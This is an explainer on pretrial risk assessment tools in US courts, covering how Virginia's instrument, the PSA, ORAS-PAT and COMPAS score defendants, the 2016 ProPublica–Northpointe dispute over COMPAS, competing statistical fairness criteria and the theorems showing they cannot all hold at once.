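# Algorithmic accountability in courts: stated fairness criteria and public audits of pretrial risk tools

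## What is a pretrial risk tool, and who is responsible for it?

A pretrial risk tool is a scoring method that estimates the chance that an arrested person, if released, will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. Courts in many American states use one when deciding on bail. With most tools, a court employee looks up a handful of facts, mainly about the person's criminal record, adds up the points for each, and reports the result to the judge. Developers set the points by studying people whom courts released in earlier years, and they give more weight to the facts most closely associated with missed court dates or new arrests.

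*Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal, attributes much of the recent interest in the tools to dissatisfaction with cash bail, which keeps people in jail if they cannot pay. The idea is older in Virginia, where a state commission found in 1989 that half of the jail population was awaiting trial or sentencing and recommended a risk instrument for judges, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025).

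Critics doubt that scores built on arrest records can treat racial groups fairly, and a 2016 dispute over a tool named COMPAS was largely about what "fairly" means. One proposed remedy is a fairness proposition, which is a public, testable statement of which fairness criterion a tool should meet, for which groups, outcome and cut-off, and within what tolerance. Independent examiners would then audit the tool against that statement and publish the results. Someone has to commit to the statement, but several bodies control what reaches the judge.

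### From booking to the release decision

Virginia is a convenient example because its statute, scoring manual and annual figures are public. The defendant in this invented case is a 22-year-old man arrested for felony theft. He was already free on bail, without supervision, in an earlier case. He has one misdemeanor conviction, missed one court date last year and has no job. He has never been sentenced to jail, has lived at the same address for more than six months and does not use drugs.

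Police book the defendant into the local jail, where an officer of the pretrial services agency checks whether he qualifies for an assessment. The agency is a local body that prepares information for bail hearings and supervises people after release. He qualifies under the state's manual, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2021), if he is an adult, faces a charge that carries jail time and was not already in custody on another matter. If he posts bond before the officer gets to him, he may leave without a score.

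The officer pulls the man's criminal and driving records and interviews him. The interview used to be compulsory, but the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 526* (2026), an April 2026 law, made it optional and required a risk assessment instead. The officer then enters eight facts into a case management program, which adds the points: 3 for the felony theft charge, 2 for the pending case, 2 for the old conviction and 1 for unemployment. The total is 8 out of a possible 14, which puts him at the fourth of six risk levels.

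Virginia then uses a second table, called the Praxis, which has an entry for each combination of risk level and type of charge. For level 4 and a non-violent felony, the entry is release with supervision, which means a meeting every other week and a reminder before each court date. If police had also found an illegally concealed gun on him, his score would still be 8 and his level still 4, but the entry would change to detention because firearm charges are in the same column as violent felonies.

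The officer may depart from the grid with a written reason, but each agency's recommendations must agree with it at least 85% of the time. The officer can also add notes on anything the points don't cover, such as a conviction that is 20 years old. The judge then decides whether to release the man on his promise to return, set a bond or deny bail, and may reject the recommendation. The officer records whether the decision matched the recommendation and, if not, why.

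### Tool, score and release matrix

The tool is the list of items and their points. The score is the result for one person. The release matrix is the local table, such as Virginia's Praxis, that turns scores and charges into a recommended release condition. Arguments about "the algorithm" often fail to distinguish these. The software adds to the confusion because the *PSA Scoring App*, which automates the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), both calculates the scores and applies the local matrix.

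The matrix is a policy choice. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organization that helps jurisdictions use the PSA, advises each jurisdiction to write its own matrix through a committee that usually includes judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police and pretrial staff. The organization's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves out detention on the grounds that federal and state law settle who is eligible for it and that the matrix applies only after a judge has chosen release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2022) also rules out money bail. By contrast, nine of the thirty boxes in Virginia's Praxis contain a recommendation to detain.

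Localities also add rules that override the scores. A person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low on the PSA, but many jurisdictions tell judges to consider stricter conditions in such cases whatever the score. Other jurisdictions had no matrix when the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2023) was published, including Alameda, Los Angeles and Modoc Counties, three of the 17 California courts in a state pilot program. Napa County kept its tool but replaced its matrix in December 2021, so the same score could lead to a different recommendation after the change.

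### Four tool families

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now named Arnold Ventures, created the **Public Safety Assessment (PSA)**. The tool uses nine factors and needs no interview. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) shows how every point is assigned. The same organization's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as statewide users, along with many counties, including Los Angeles, Cook (Chicago) and Harris (Houston). The newest entries, such as Guilford County in North Carolina, date from 2026.

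The **Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI)** belongs to the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services, though the National Center for State Courts' *About Risk Assessment* credits the company Luminosity as developer. It gives a single risk level for any pretrial failure, whether a missed court date or a new arrest. Both an older version with five levels and a revised version with six have been in use. In fiscal year 2025, 32 of Virginia's 35 pretrial agencies used the instrument, but the department expects the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to replace it statewide by the end of 2028.

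**ORAS-PAT.** Edward Latessa and the University of Cincinnati developed the Ohio Risk Assessment System's Pretrial Assessment Tool in 2009 with Ohio's corrections department. It predicts missed court dates and new offenses from seven items and requires an interview of about 15 minutes, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT)*. It is unclear how widely the tool is used now. The National Center for State Courts includes Ohio and Indiana in an undated list. Four of the California pilot counties used it in 2023, but one of them, Ventura, has since appeared on the PSA's list.

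**COMPAS.** The company Northpointe, now Equivant, built COMPAS to help corrections departments manage their cases, and courts later adopted it for other purposes, including sentencing. According to The Appeal, it predicts rearrest within two years, a much longer period than most bail decisions concern. COMPAS is proprietary, unlike the other three tools, whose scoring rules are public, and a comparison by the R Street Institute (2023) could list only broad categories of input, such as criminal history and family. Its use in bail hearings in 2025 and 2026 is less certain than that of the other three.

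The invented defendant shows how much the choice of tool matters. The ORAS-PAT points below come from a score sheet in another state's legislative record, the Vermont Legislature's *Ohio Risk Assessment Pretrial Assessment Tool (ORAS-PAT)* (2016).

| Fact about the man | VPRAI | PSA, missed court | PSA, new arrest | ORAS-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, first arrest before 32 | – | – | 2 | 1 |
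| Felony theft charge | 3 | – | – | – |
| Pending case | 2 | 1 | 3 | – |
| One misdemeanor conviction | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| One missed court date last year | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No job | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| **Total points** | 8 of 14 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 9 |
| **Level** | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 |

A dash means the tool has no such item. The theft charge is the largest part of his VPRAI score and adds no points to the others. His youth raises his PSA score for a new arrest. Half of his ORAS-PAT points come from being out of work. He has no violence flag on the PSA.

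### Counting right and wrong predictions

To check a tool, researchers compare scores with what happened after release. They first pick a cut-off. People who score at or above the level that the court treats as high risk count as flagged. Suppose that a court releases 1,000 people, with these results:

| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 600 | 700 |
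| **Total** | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who had a new arrest, 250 of 1,000 or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged, 150 of 750 or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool did not flag, 100 of 250 or 40%. Of the 300 people flagged, 150 had a new arrest, or 50%.

The false positive rate is easily confused with the share of flagged people who had no new arrest. The same 150 people are a fifth of everyone without a new arrest, which is the false positive rate, and half of everyone flagged. The figures also depend on the cut-off. If the court raises it, the tool flags fewer people who are not arrested again and misses more who are.

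Any such table leaves out people who stayed in jail, since they had no chance to miss court. The arrests it records also reflect what police did as well as what the person did.

The usual accuracy measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The measure does not assess fairness between groups, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Two groups can have the same value even if the same score corresponds to twice the rate of new arrests in one group as in the other.

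### Validation and public audit

Validation is a statistical check of how well scores predict outcomes in a given population. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2021) says the aim is a strong correlation between a tool's items and scores and the pretrial outcomes of interest. It advises validating the PSA before using it in a new place or, if that is impossible, after one year, and then again every few years.

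The repetition is needed because tools lose accuracy when they move to places with different laws, practices and people. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* calls this loss "predictive shrinkage". In the jurisdictions where researchers developed and tested the PSA, a score of 1 was associated with success in about 90% of cases. A county that adopts the tool cannot know its own rate until it has local data.

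A tool can pass validation without anyone comparing its results across demographic groups. In the 1,000-person example, a validator could report that 50% of flagged people and 14% of the others had a new arrest, and conclude that the scores work. In a public audit, someone independent of the developer examines whether a tool meets a stated standard and publishes the findings. If the developer had promised that false positive rates would differ by no more than five percentage points between racial groups, the auditor would split the table by race and check whether the rates, 20% overall, differed by more than that. Without such a promise, the auditor can still report the gap but has no agreed basis for calling it a failure.

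### Who answers for what

The Code of Virginia's *Pretrial Services Act* divides responsibility for pretrial risk tools. It requires the Department of Criminal Justice Services to develop the risk instruments and set standards for their use. Local agencies assess defendants and make recommendations, and judicial officers decide. The Department also reviews the agencies each year and can suspend their funding, so it both develops the VPRAI and oversees the agencies that use it.

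A foundation owns the PSA and sets terms for its use, while a local committee writes the matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research stresses that the tool itself recommends neither release nor detention. The two six-point scales have no built-in line for high risk, so each locality draws one when it decides which scores bring stricter conditions. Two counties with identical defendants and identical scores can have different false positive rates solely because they draw that line differently. The PSA's developer could state, without having seen any county's matrix, that each score should correspond to the same rate of new arrests in every group. A promise about false positives on those scales would need a cut-off, which the county controls.

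Pretrial agencies also influence the scores. The VPRAI gives 2 points for a history of drug abuse, which the officer judges from records and the interview, without needing a clinical diagnosis. If an officer decided that the invented defendant had such a history, his total would rise to 10 and his level to 5, and the Praxis would prescribe weekly meetings instead of fortnightly ones. An audit of only the items and weights would miss any difference in how officers apply this item to different groups.

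Legislatures decide what the public can see about pretrial programs and their risk tools. Virginia's Department must report every year on each agency's funding, caseload and compliance with state standards, and on how many supervised defendants appear in court and avoid new arrests. The Code of Virginia does not require the report to cover the accuracy of the risk scores or any comparison between groups. California's Senate Bill 36 of 2019 goes further by requiring the Judicial Council of California to publish each pilot county's tool and matrix; the tool's predictive accuracy by gender, race or ethnicity, and type of offense; and how often judges depart from the recommendation.

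## What can a developer mean by calling a risk tool fair?

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the risk tool COMPAS was biased against black defendants in Broward County, Florida. Northpointe, the company that sold the tool, answered that COMPAS was equally accurate for black and white defendants. Both relied on the same records, but they disagreed because each tested a different meaning of "fair". Northpointe had not committed to either meaning in its user guide.

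### The Broward County dispute

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests for petty theft. An 18-year-old black woman who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter received a risk score of 8 out of 10. A 41-year-old white man who had shoplifted tools, and who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, received a 3. Two years later she had no new charges, which made her a false positive, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse, which made him a false negative.

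ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters looked for a pattern beyond the two cases. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly for release decisions before trial, so the reporters kept the 11,757 people who had a score from that stage. They used names and birth dates to match people to court and jail records, and found errors in about 4% of a sample they checked. The comparison of errors covers 7,214 people. The reporters counted a person as flagged at a score of 5 or more, which includes the company's "medium" and "high" bands. The outcome was a new offense within two years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

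| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **False negative rate** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **Share of flagged people with a new arrest** | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who had no new arrest, the tool had flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe defended the tool using the bottom row. Its *Response to ProPublica* objected that the reporters had ignored the difference in base rates, which were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in this sample.

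The two sides were testing these propositions:

- *ProPublica:* among people with no new arrest, the tool flags the same share of each race. The data contradict this by 21 percentage points.
- *Northpointe:* among people whom the tool flags, the same share of each race has a new arrest. The data support this to within 4 points.

Both results come from the same eight counts, and neither refutes the other. Northpointe dismissed ProPublica's error figures as of "no practical use" to someone working in a criminal justice agency. That view is reasonable for a judge, who sees the score but does not yet know what the person will do. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has more reason to care how often the tool flags people like him. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

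The reporters confused the two measures in their reply to Northpointe. They wrote that 45% of the black defendants with higher-risk scores had been misclassified, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Those percentages are the shares of defendants with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged as higher risk. Among the defendants it flagged, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so this error rate was slightly higher for white defendants.

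Nobody had fixed a fairness test for COMPAS before the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, the tool's developer. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) reports the area under the curve from seven studies, mostly around 0.7, and adds that the company's work in Michigan found "no significant differences in the predictive validity for different ethnic groups". Its chapter on validity names no fairness criterion. The company first defended COMPAS under the headings "accuracy equity", which here means a similar area under the curve for each race, and "predictive parity" in its response to ProPublica. In 2018, the company, by then renamed equivant, also pointed out in *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* that race is not an input. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the rhetoric of the dispute, lists the choice of classification error first among the strategies used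 in it. ProPublica had a precedent for its choice, a 2006 study of a different tool, but it also ran regressions and compared several other statistics.

### Six criteria

A developer who wanted to define "fair" in advance could choose from at least six criteria. In the formulas below, G is a person's group, and a and b are any two groups. S is the score. F is 1 if the tool flags the person and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if the person has a new arrest and 0 if not. The upright bar means "among", so P(F = 1 | Y = 0) is the share flagged among people with no new arrest.

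**Excluding protected traits** means that the tool does not use a person's race, sex or other trait that the law protects. If x stands for all the other recorded facts, then for every x:

score(x, a) = score(x, b)

Auditors need the inputs and the scoring rule to check whether a developer has kept this promise, since they cannot tell from arrest outcomes. Northpointe gave ProPublica only the basics of its formula. A tool may also keep the promise for one trait but not another. According to the 2012 guide, COMPAS by default converts a woman's raw result to a score from 1 to 10 by comparing her with other women, so sex can affect the score even though race does not.

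The criterion permits items closely associated with race, such as a criminal record, and removing a trait can make scores less accurate for some groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) describes a diabetes risk model that left out race. Asian patients whose risk it estimated at 1.15% had an actual rate close to 2%.

**Calibration within groups** means that at each score, the same share of every group has the predicted outcome. For every score s:

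P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova calls this "test fairness" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) and finds that COMPAS came close to it in the Broward data. Some writers use a stricter version in which the score must also equal the share of people with a new arrest, so 30% of people who score 0.3 must have one. COMPAS scores cannot meet that version because they are ranks. A score of 4 means that about 60% of a comparison group looks riskier, not that the person has a 40% chance of arrest.

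**Predictive parity** applies the same idea to everyone above the cut-off at once:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = b)

A tool can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity. Suppose that 30% of people who score 5 and 70% of people who score 9 are arrested again, whatever their group. If flagged people in one group are split evenly between the two scores, 50% of them will be arrested again. If three-quarters of flagged people in the other group score 5 and the rest score 9, only 40% will. Predictive parity also leaves out everyone below the cut-off. In Broward, 35% of unflagged black defendants and 29% of unflagged white defendants were arrested again, a wider gap than the one Northpointe cited.

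**Error rate balance**, which computer scientists often call equalized odds, requires two equalities:

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = b)

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = b)

The top line compares false positive rates and the bottom line compares false negative rates. A developer could promise just one of the two, but should say so.

**Equal flagging rates** leave the outcome out altogether:

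P(F = 1 | G = a) = P(F = 1 | G = b)

An auditor can check this on the day of scoring, without waiting for outcomes. In Broward County, COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants. ProPublica compared those figures with the groups' rearrest rates, 51% and 39%, and argued that the tool flagged too many black defendants and too few white ones. That argument relies on a different criterion, under which each group's flagged share should match its rearrest rate.

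**Similar treatment of similar individuals** compares people instead of groups. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, trace the formal version to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. For any two people x and y:

D(result for x, result for y) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d measures how different the two people's situations are, and D how different their results are. The inequality means that small differences between people can lead only to small differences in results. Choosing d is the hard part. The invented defendant in the previous section got half of his ORAS-PAT points for being unemployed. Whether it is fair under this criterion to score him higher than a similar man with a job depends on whether unemployment is a relevant difference, and the formula doesn't settle that. Nguyen and colleagues found that American policies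 on these tools often adopt group criteria and ignore this one.

The promises below use a tolerance of five percentage points where one applies.

| Criterion | Promise that a developer could publish | COMPAS in Broward County |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding protected traits | "Changing a person's recorded race or sex, and nothing else, never changes the score." | Race is not an input; sex may affect the conversion to a 1–10 score |
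| Calibration within groups | "At each score, the share of people with a new arrest differs between groups by no more than five points." | Close, according to Chouldechova |
| Predictive parity | "Among flagged people, the share with a new arrest differs between groups by no more than five points." | Met: 63% and 59% |
| Error rate balance | "False positive rates differ between groups by no more than five points, and so do false negative rates." | Not met: 45% and 23%; 28% and 48% |
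| Equal flagging rates | "The share of people flagged differs between groups by no more than five points." | Not met: 59% and 35% |
| Similar treatment | "Two people who differ only in the minor ways on our published list score within one point of each other." | Nothing to test without a list |

No developer could safely sign all six. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both predictive parity and error rate balance.

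### What a complete promise has to fix

The promises in the table are still too vague to audit. A complete fairness claim must also specify the groups, outcome, follow-up period, cut-off, population and tolerance. The Broward figures show how much each of these can matter.

The cut-off and the tolerance caused one of the sharper exchanges in 2016. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rates by counting medium scores as flagged. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that the disparity was starker with high scores alone. Both had a point:

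| Flagged at | Black false positive rate | White false positive rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 45% | 23% | 21 points | 1.9 |
| 8 or more | 16% | 5% | 11 points | about 3 |

Suppose Northpointe had promised that the false positive rates of its "high-risk" label for black and white defendants would differ by no more than 15 percentage points. The tool meets that standard at a cut-off of 8 but not at a cut-off of 5. If the company had instead promised that neither rate would be more than double the other, the tool would meet the standard at 5 but not at 8. Nobody could test either promise unless the company also stated the cut-off.

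Tolerances borrowed from other fields need the same care. Some computer scientists use the "four-fifths rule" from employment, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, an article on the Georgetown Law Technology Review's site, criticizes it as a crude test that is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. The rule is also ambiguous for a risk tool, because the result depends on whether being flagged or not being flagged counts as selection. If a tool flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, the ratio of flagged shares is 50%, which fails, but the ratio of unflagged shares (90% to 95%) is about 95%, which passes.

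The choice of outcome matters because "new arrest" covers very different events. Angwin and colleagues counted misdemeanors as minor as driving with an expired license. When they looked at violent crime alone, only 21% of flagged black defendants and 17% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of an offense. In *Measures of Fairness for NYC's Supervised Release Risk Model*, Kristian Lum and Tarak Shah warn that a biased outcome measure can hide bias in the tool. If two groups commit offenses equally often but police arrest one of them more, a tool can match the arrest figures perfectly while exaggerating that group's risk of offending.

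An error in ProPublica's data shows why the follow-up period needs to be exact. The reporters meant to include only people they could follow for two years. Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that they had applied this rule only to people with no new arrest, and had kept people with a new arrest whose two years were not yet up. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the false positive rates, because those are calculated only from people with no new arrest. But the share of flagged people with a new arrest falls, so the 63% and 59% that supported Northpointe are both too high.

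An audit can reveal disparities only between the groups it compares. Of the 7,214 people in the error analysis, 1,064 were neither black nor white. Melissa Hamilton's *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same dataset to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and its subtitle refers to evidence of disparate impact on them. ProPublica also found that, among people COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2% of men had a new offense within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A gap like this is unsurprising if Broward used the default conversion in the company's guide, because a high score would then mean that a woman was risky compared with other women.

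The studies in the 2012 guide covered people on probation, on parole or leaving prison in three states, so they could not show whether COMPAS worked equally well for people awaiting trial in a Florida jail. Agencies can also choose which comparison group COMPAS uses to set its scores, so a score of 8 may not represent the same level of risk in two different counties. Northpointe suggested that ProPublica's data might mix scores from different comparison groups.

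A complete promise might read: "Among people whom Broward County releases before trial in 2027 and who are not arrested for a new misdemeanor or felony within six months of release, the share who scored 5 or more will differ by no more than five percentage points between any two of the black, white and Hispanic groups." The wording is clumsy, but two auditors with the same records should agree on whether the tool met the promise.

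### Which criteria measure fairness?

A developer's fairness claim can be testable and still rest on a statistic that doesn't measure fairness. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued since 2016 about whether any of these statistics does.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman defends a version of ProPublica's concern. She argues that when a score means the same thing for every group, a judge knows what to believe about a defendant, but fairness usually concerns what the judge should do, so equal predictive accuracy is the wrong kind of measure. She instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In Broward, COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among black defendants, about three to two, and 349 and 461 among white defendants, about three to four. How many harmless people a court should be willing to detain to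 prevent one new offense depends on how bad each mistake is, and it is hard to see why the answer should vary by race.

Hellman regards unequal ratios as an important reason to suspect unfairness, though she does not say they are unfair in themselves. A developer who accepted her view might promise to investigate and explain any gap above a certain size. This commitment is weaker than error rate balance, but the developer could honestly make it.

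In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the group criteria are not necessary for fairness. He imagines people who each hold a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. They are split between two rooms, and a forecaster predicts heads for every coin whose chance is above one half. The method looks perfectly fair because the forecaster uses the best possible information and ignores which room each person is in.

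Suppose that room A has 80 coins with a 75% chance of heads and 20 with a 25% chance, and that room B has 20 of the first kind and 80 of the second. On average, 35 coins in room A land tails, and the forecaster wrongly predicts heads for 20 of them, a false positive rate of 57%. In room B, the rate is 5 out of 65, or 8%. Hedden varies the coins further and concludes that, of the standard criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

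Robert Long, also writing in 2021, argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One reason to take this seriously is that a group's rate can change without anyone being treated differently. If Broward police had arrested another 1,000 white people, all of whom scored below 5 and did not reoffend, the white false positive rate would have dropped from 23% to 14%, widening the racial gap by nine percentage points without leaving any black defendant worse off.

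The main reply to Hedden is that risk tools make a different kind of prediction from the one in his example. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a paper she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They distinguish predictions based on facts about one individual, like the label on a coin, from predictions based on data about other people. Risk tools make the second kind, as when a man gets points for having no job because unemployed people in an earlier sample did worse. The coauthors argue that group criteria may still be requirements of fairness for such predictions. This seems right as a limit on Hedden's example, which shows that unequal error rates can be compatible with fairness, but not that they were in Broward. The reply does not refute Long's argument or establish which group criterion a tool ought to meet.

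Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle for choosing between fairness criteria. Under it, a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes do not have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. The choice of criterion then depends largely on what justifies detention. If detention is justified by whether the person would be arrested again, everyone who would not be should have the same chance of being flagged, which leads to error rate balance. If it is justified by the risk a court can estimate from the evidence, people with equal risk should face the same cut-off, and different error rates are acceptable. Courts can act only on estimates, which favors the second answer, but a person detained because of a wrong estimate may reasonably prefer the first.

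Calibration also has a serious weakness, because a tool can satisfy it while judging people only by race. A tool that gave every black defendant in Broward a score of 51% and every white defendant a score of 39% would meet even the strict version of calibration on ProPublica's figures. Flagging people by coin toss, meanwhile, would give every group the same expected error rates and flagging rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one group fares relative to another, from non-comparative ones. Someone jailed because of a coin toss has a good non-comparative complaint even if the coin is equally bad for everybody, so a sensible fairness claim would include a minimum level of accuracy alongside any comparison between groups.

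There may also be better criteria than the ones in common use. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a condition called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration but keeps some of its attractive properties. Unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with error rate balance outside trivial cases.

Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, would judge a tool by whether its use places a net burden on a racial minority over the long run, including the harm that detention does to families and neighborhoods. He rejects comparisons of a tool's statistics and considers false positive rates irrelevant to racial equity. A developer alone could not promise that a tool will avoid such a burden, because the burden depends on whom police arrest, where a county sets its cut-off and what judges do with the score.

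## Why can one tool not meet every fairness criterion, and what does each choice cost?

COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's criterion, error rate balance, and Northpointe's, predictive parity, while the groups' base rates differed. The conflict is arithmetic, so a better formula or more data cannot remove it while the tool still flags some people wrongly. A developer has to choose which criterion to promise, and the choice affects whom the tool misjudges.

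### One score, two groups

Suppose a tool sorts people into three levels, and in every group 10%, 30% and 60% of the people at those levels are rearrested. The score is therefore calibrated within groups. Group A has more people at the higher levels.

| Chance of a new arrest | Group A: people | Group A: new arrests | Group B: people | Group B: new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 600 | 60 |
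| 30% | 400 | 120 | 200 | 60 |
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 200 | 120 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 380 | 1,000 | 240 |

The base rates are 38% in group A and 24% in group B. If the court flags only the top level, 60% of flagged people in each group have a new arrest, so predictive parity holds exactly. The false positive rate is 25.8% in group A (160 of 620) but 10.5% in group B (80 of 760). The false negative rate is 36.8% in group A (140 of 380) and 50% in group B (120 of 240).

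Among people with no new arrest, the tool flags members of group A about two and a half times as often as members of group B, even though it treats people with the same score the same way. As with Hedden's coins, the gap exists only because a larger share of group A is at the top level.

### The equation behind the conflict

Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* gives an equation that links these rates in any table of flagged and unflagged people. In a group of N people with base rate p, let v be the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.

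- The group has p × N people with a new arrest. The tool misses some of them and flags the rest, which is p × N × (1 − false negative rate) people.
- Those people are a share v of everyone flagged, so for each of them there are (1 − v)/v flagged people with no new arrest. If v is 60%, there are two false positives for every three correct flags.
- Multiplying the two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

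false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A, this is 0.613 × 0.667 × 0.632, or 25.8%. For group B, it is 0.316 × 0.667 × 0.5, or 10.5%.

If v and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ. It does differ when the base rates differ, so the false positive rates cannot match unless v is 100%, in which case neither group has any false positives.

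The equation also shows how much of the gap in Broward County came from the base rates. On ProPublica's counts, the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The difference in base rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, accounts for a factor of 1.63. COMPAS flagged 72% of the black defendants who were later rearrested, against 52% of the white defendants, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. The slightly higher v for black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. If v and the false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 63% higher for black defendants.

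Chouldechova then connects the error rates to punishment. If flagged people receive a harsher penalty than everyone else, the average penalty for people with no new arrest differs between groups by the difference in false positive rates times the difference in penalties between flagged and unflagged people. If the court in the invented example jailed flagged people for 30 days and released the others at once, people with no new arrest would spend an average of 7.7 days in jail in group A and 3.2 days in group B.

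### The theorem for whole scores

A court can move its cut-off, but that does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that needs no cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups in the strict sense, so that 30% of the people who score 30% have a new arrest.
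- People with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
- People with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The invented score meets only the calibration condition. It fails the other two because people with the same outcome have different average scores in the two groups: 32% in group A and 19% in group B for people with no new arrest, and 48% and 40% for people with one.

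The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with no new arrest and y the average score of people with one, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to its number of new arrests. For group A and group B, that gives:

620x + 380y = 380

760x + 240y = 240

The equations rearrange to x = 0.613 × (1 − y) and x = 0.316 × (1 − y). Both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning everyone with a new arrest scored 100% and everyone else scored 0%. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have been identical, with many solutions.

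The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the result applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out. A judge who estimates risk without a tool faces the same conflict, but nobody can audit estimates the judge never writes down.

Two groups with equal base rates can meet all the criteria together, but equal base rates do not guarantee it. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows this with two invented populations that have the same average risk. One has more people at high risk, so a single cut-off detains more people in that population and gives it a higher false positive rate.

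Equal flagging rates conflict with the other criteria too. The share of a group that a tool flags is p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates, their flagged shares differ by:

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the tool flags people with and without a new arrest equally often, which makes it no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves the same two exceptions. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the conflict from flags to whole scores. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can meet at most one of three conditions: the scores have the same distribution in both groups, they have the same distribution in both groups among people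 with the same outcome, or each score means the same thing in both groups.

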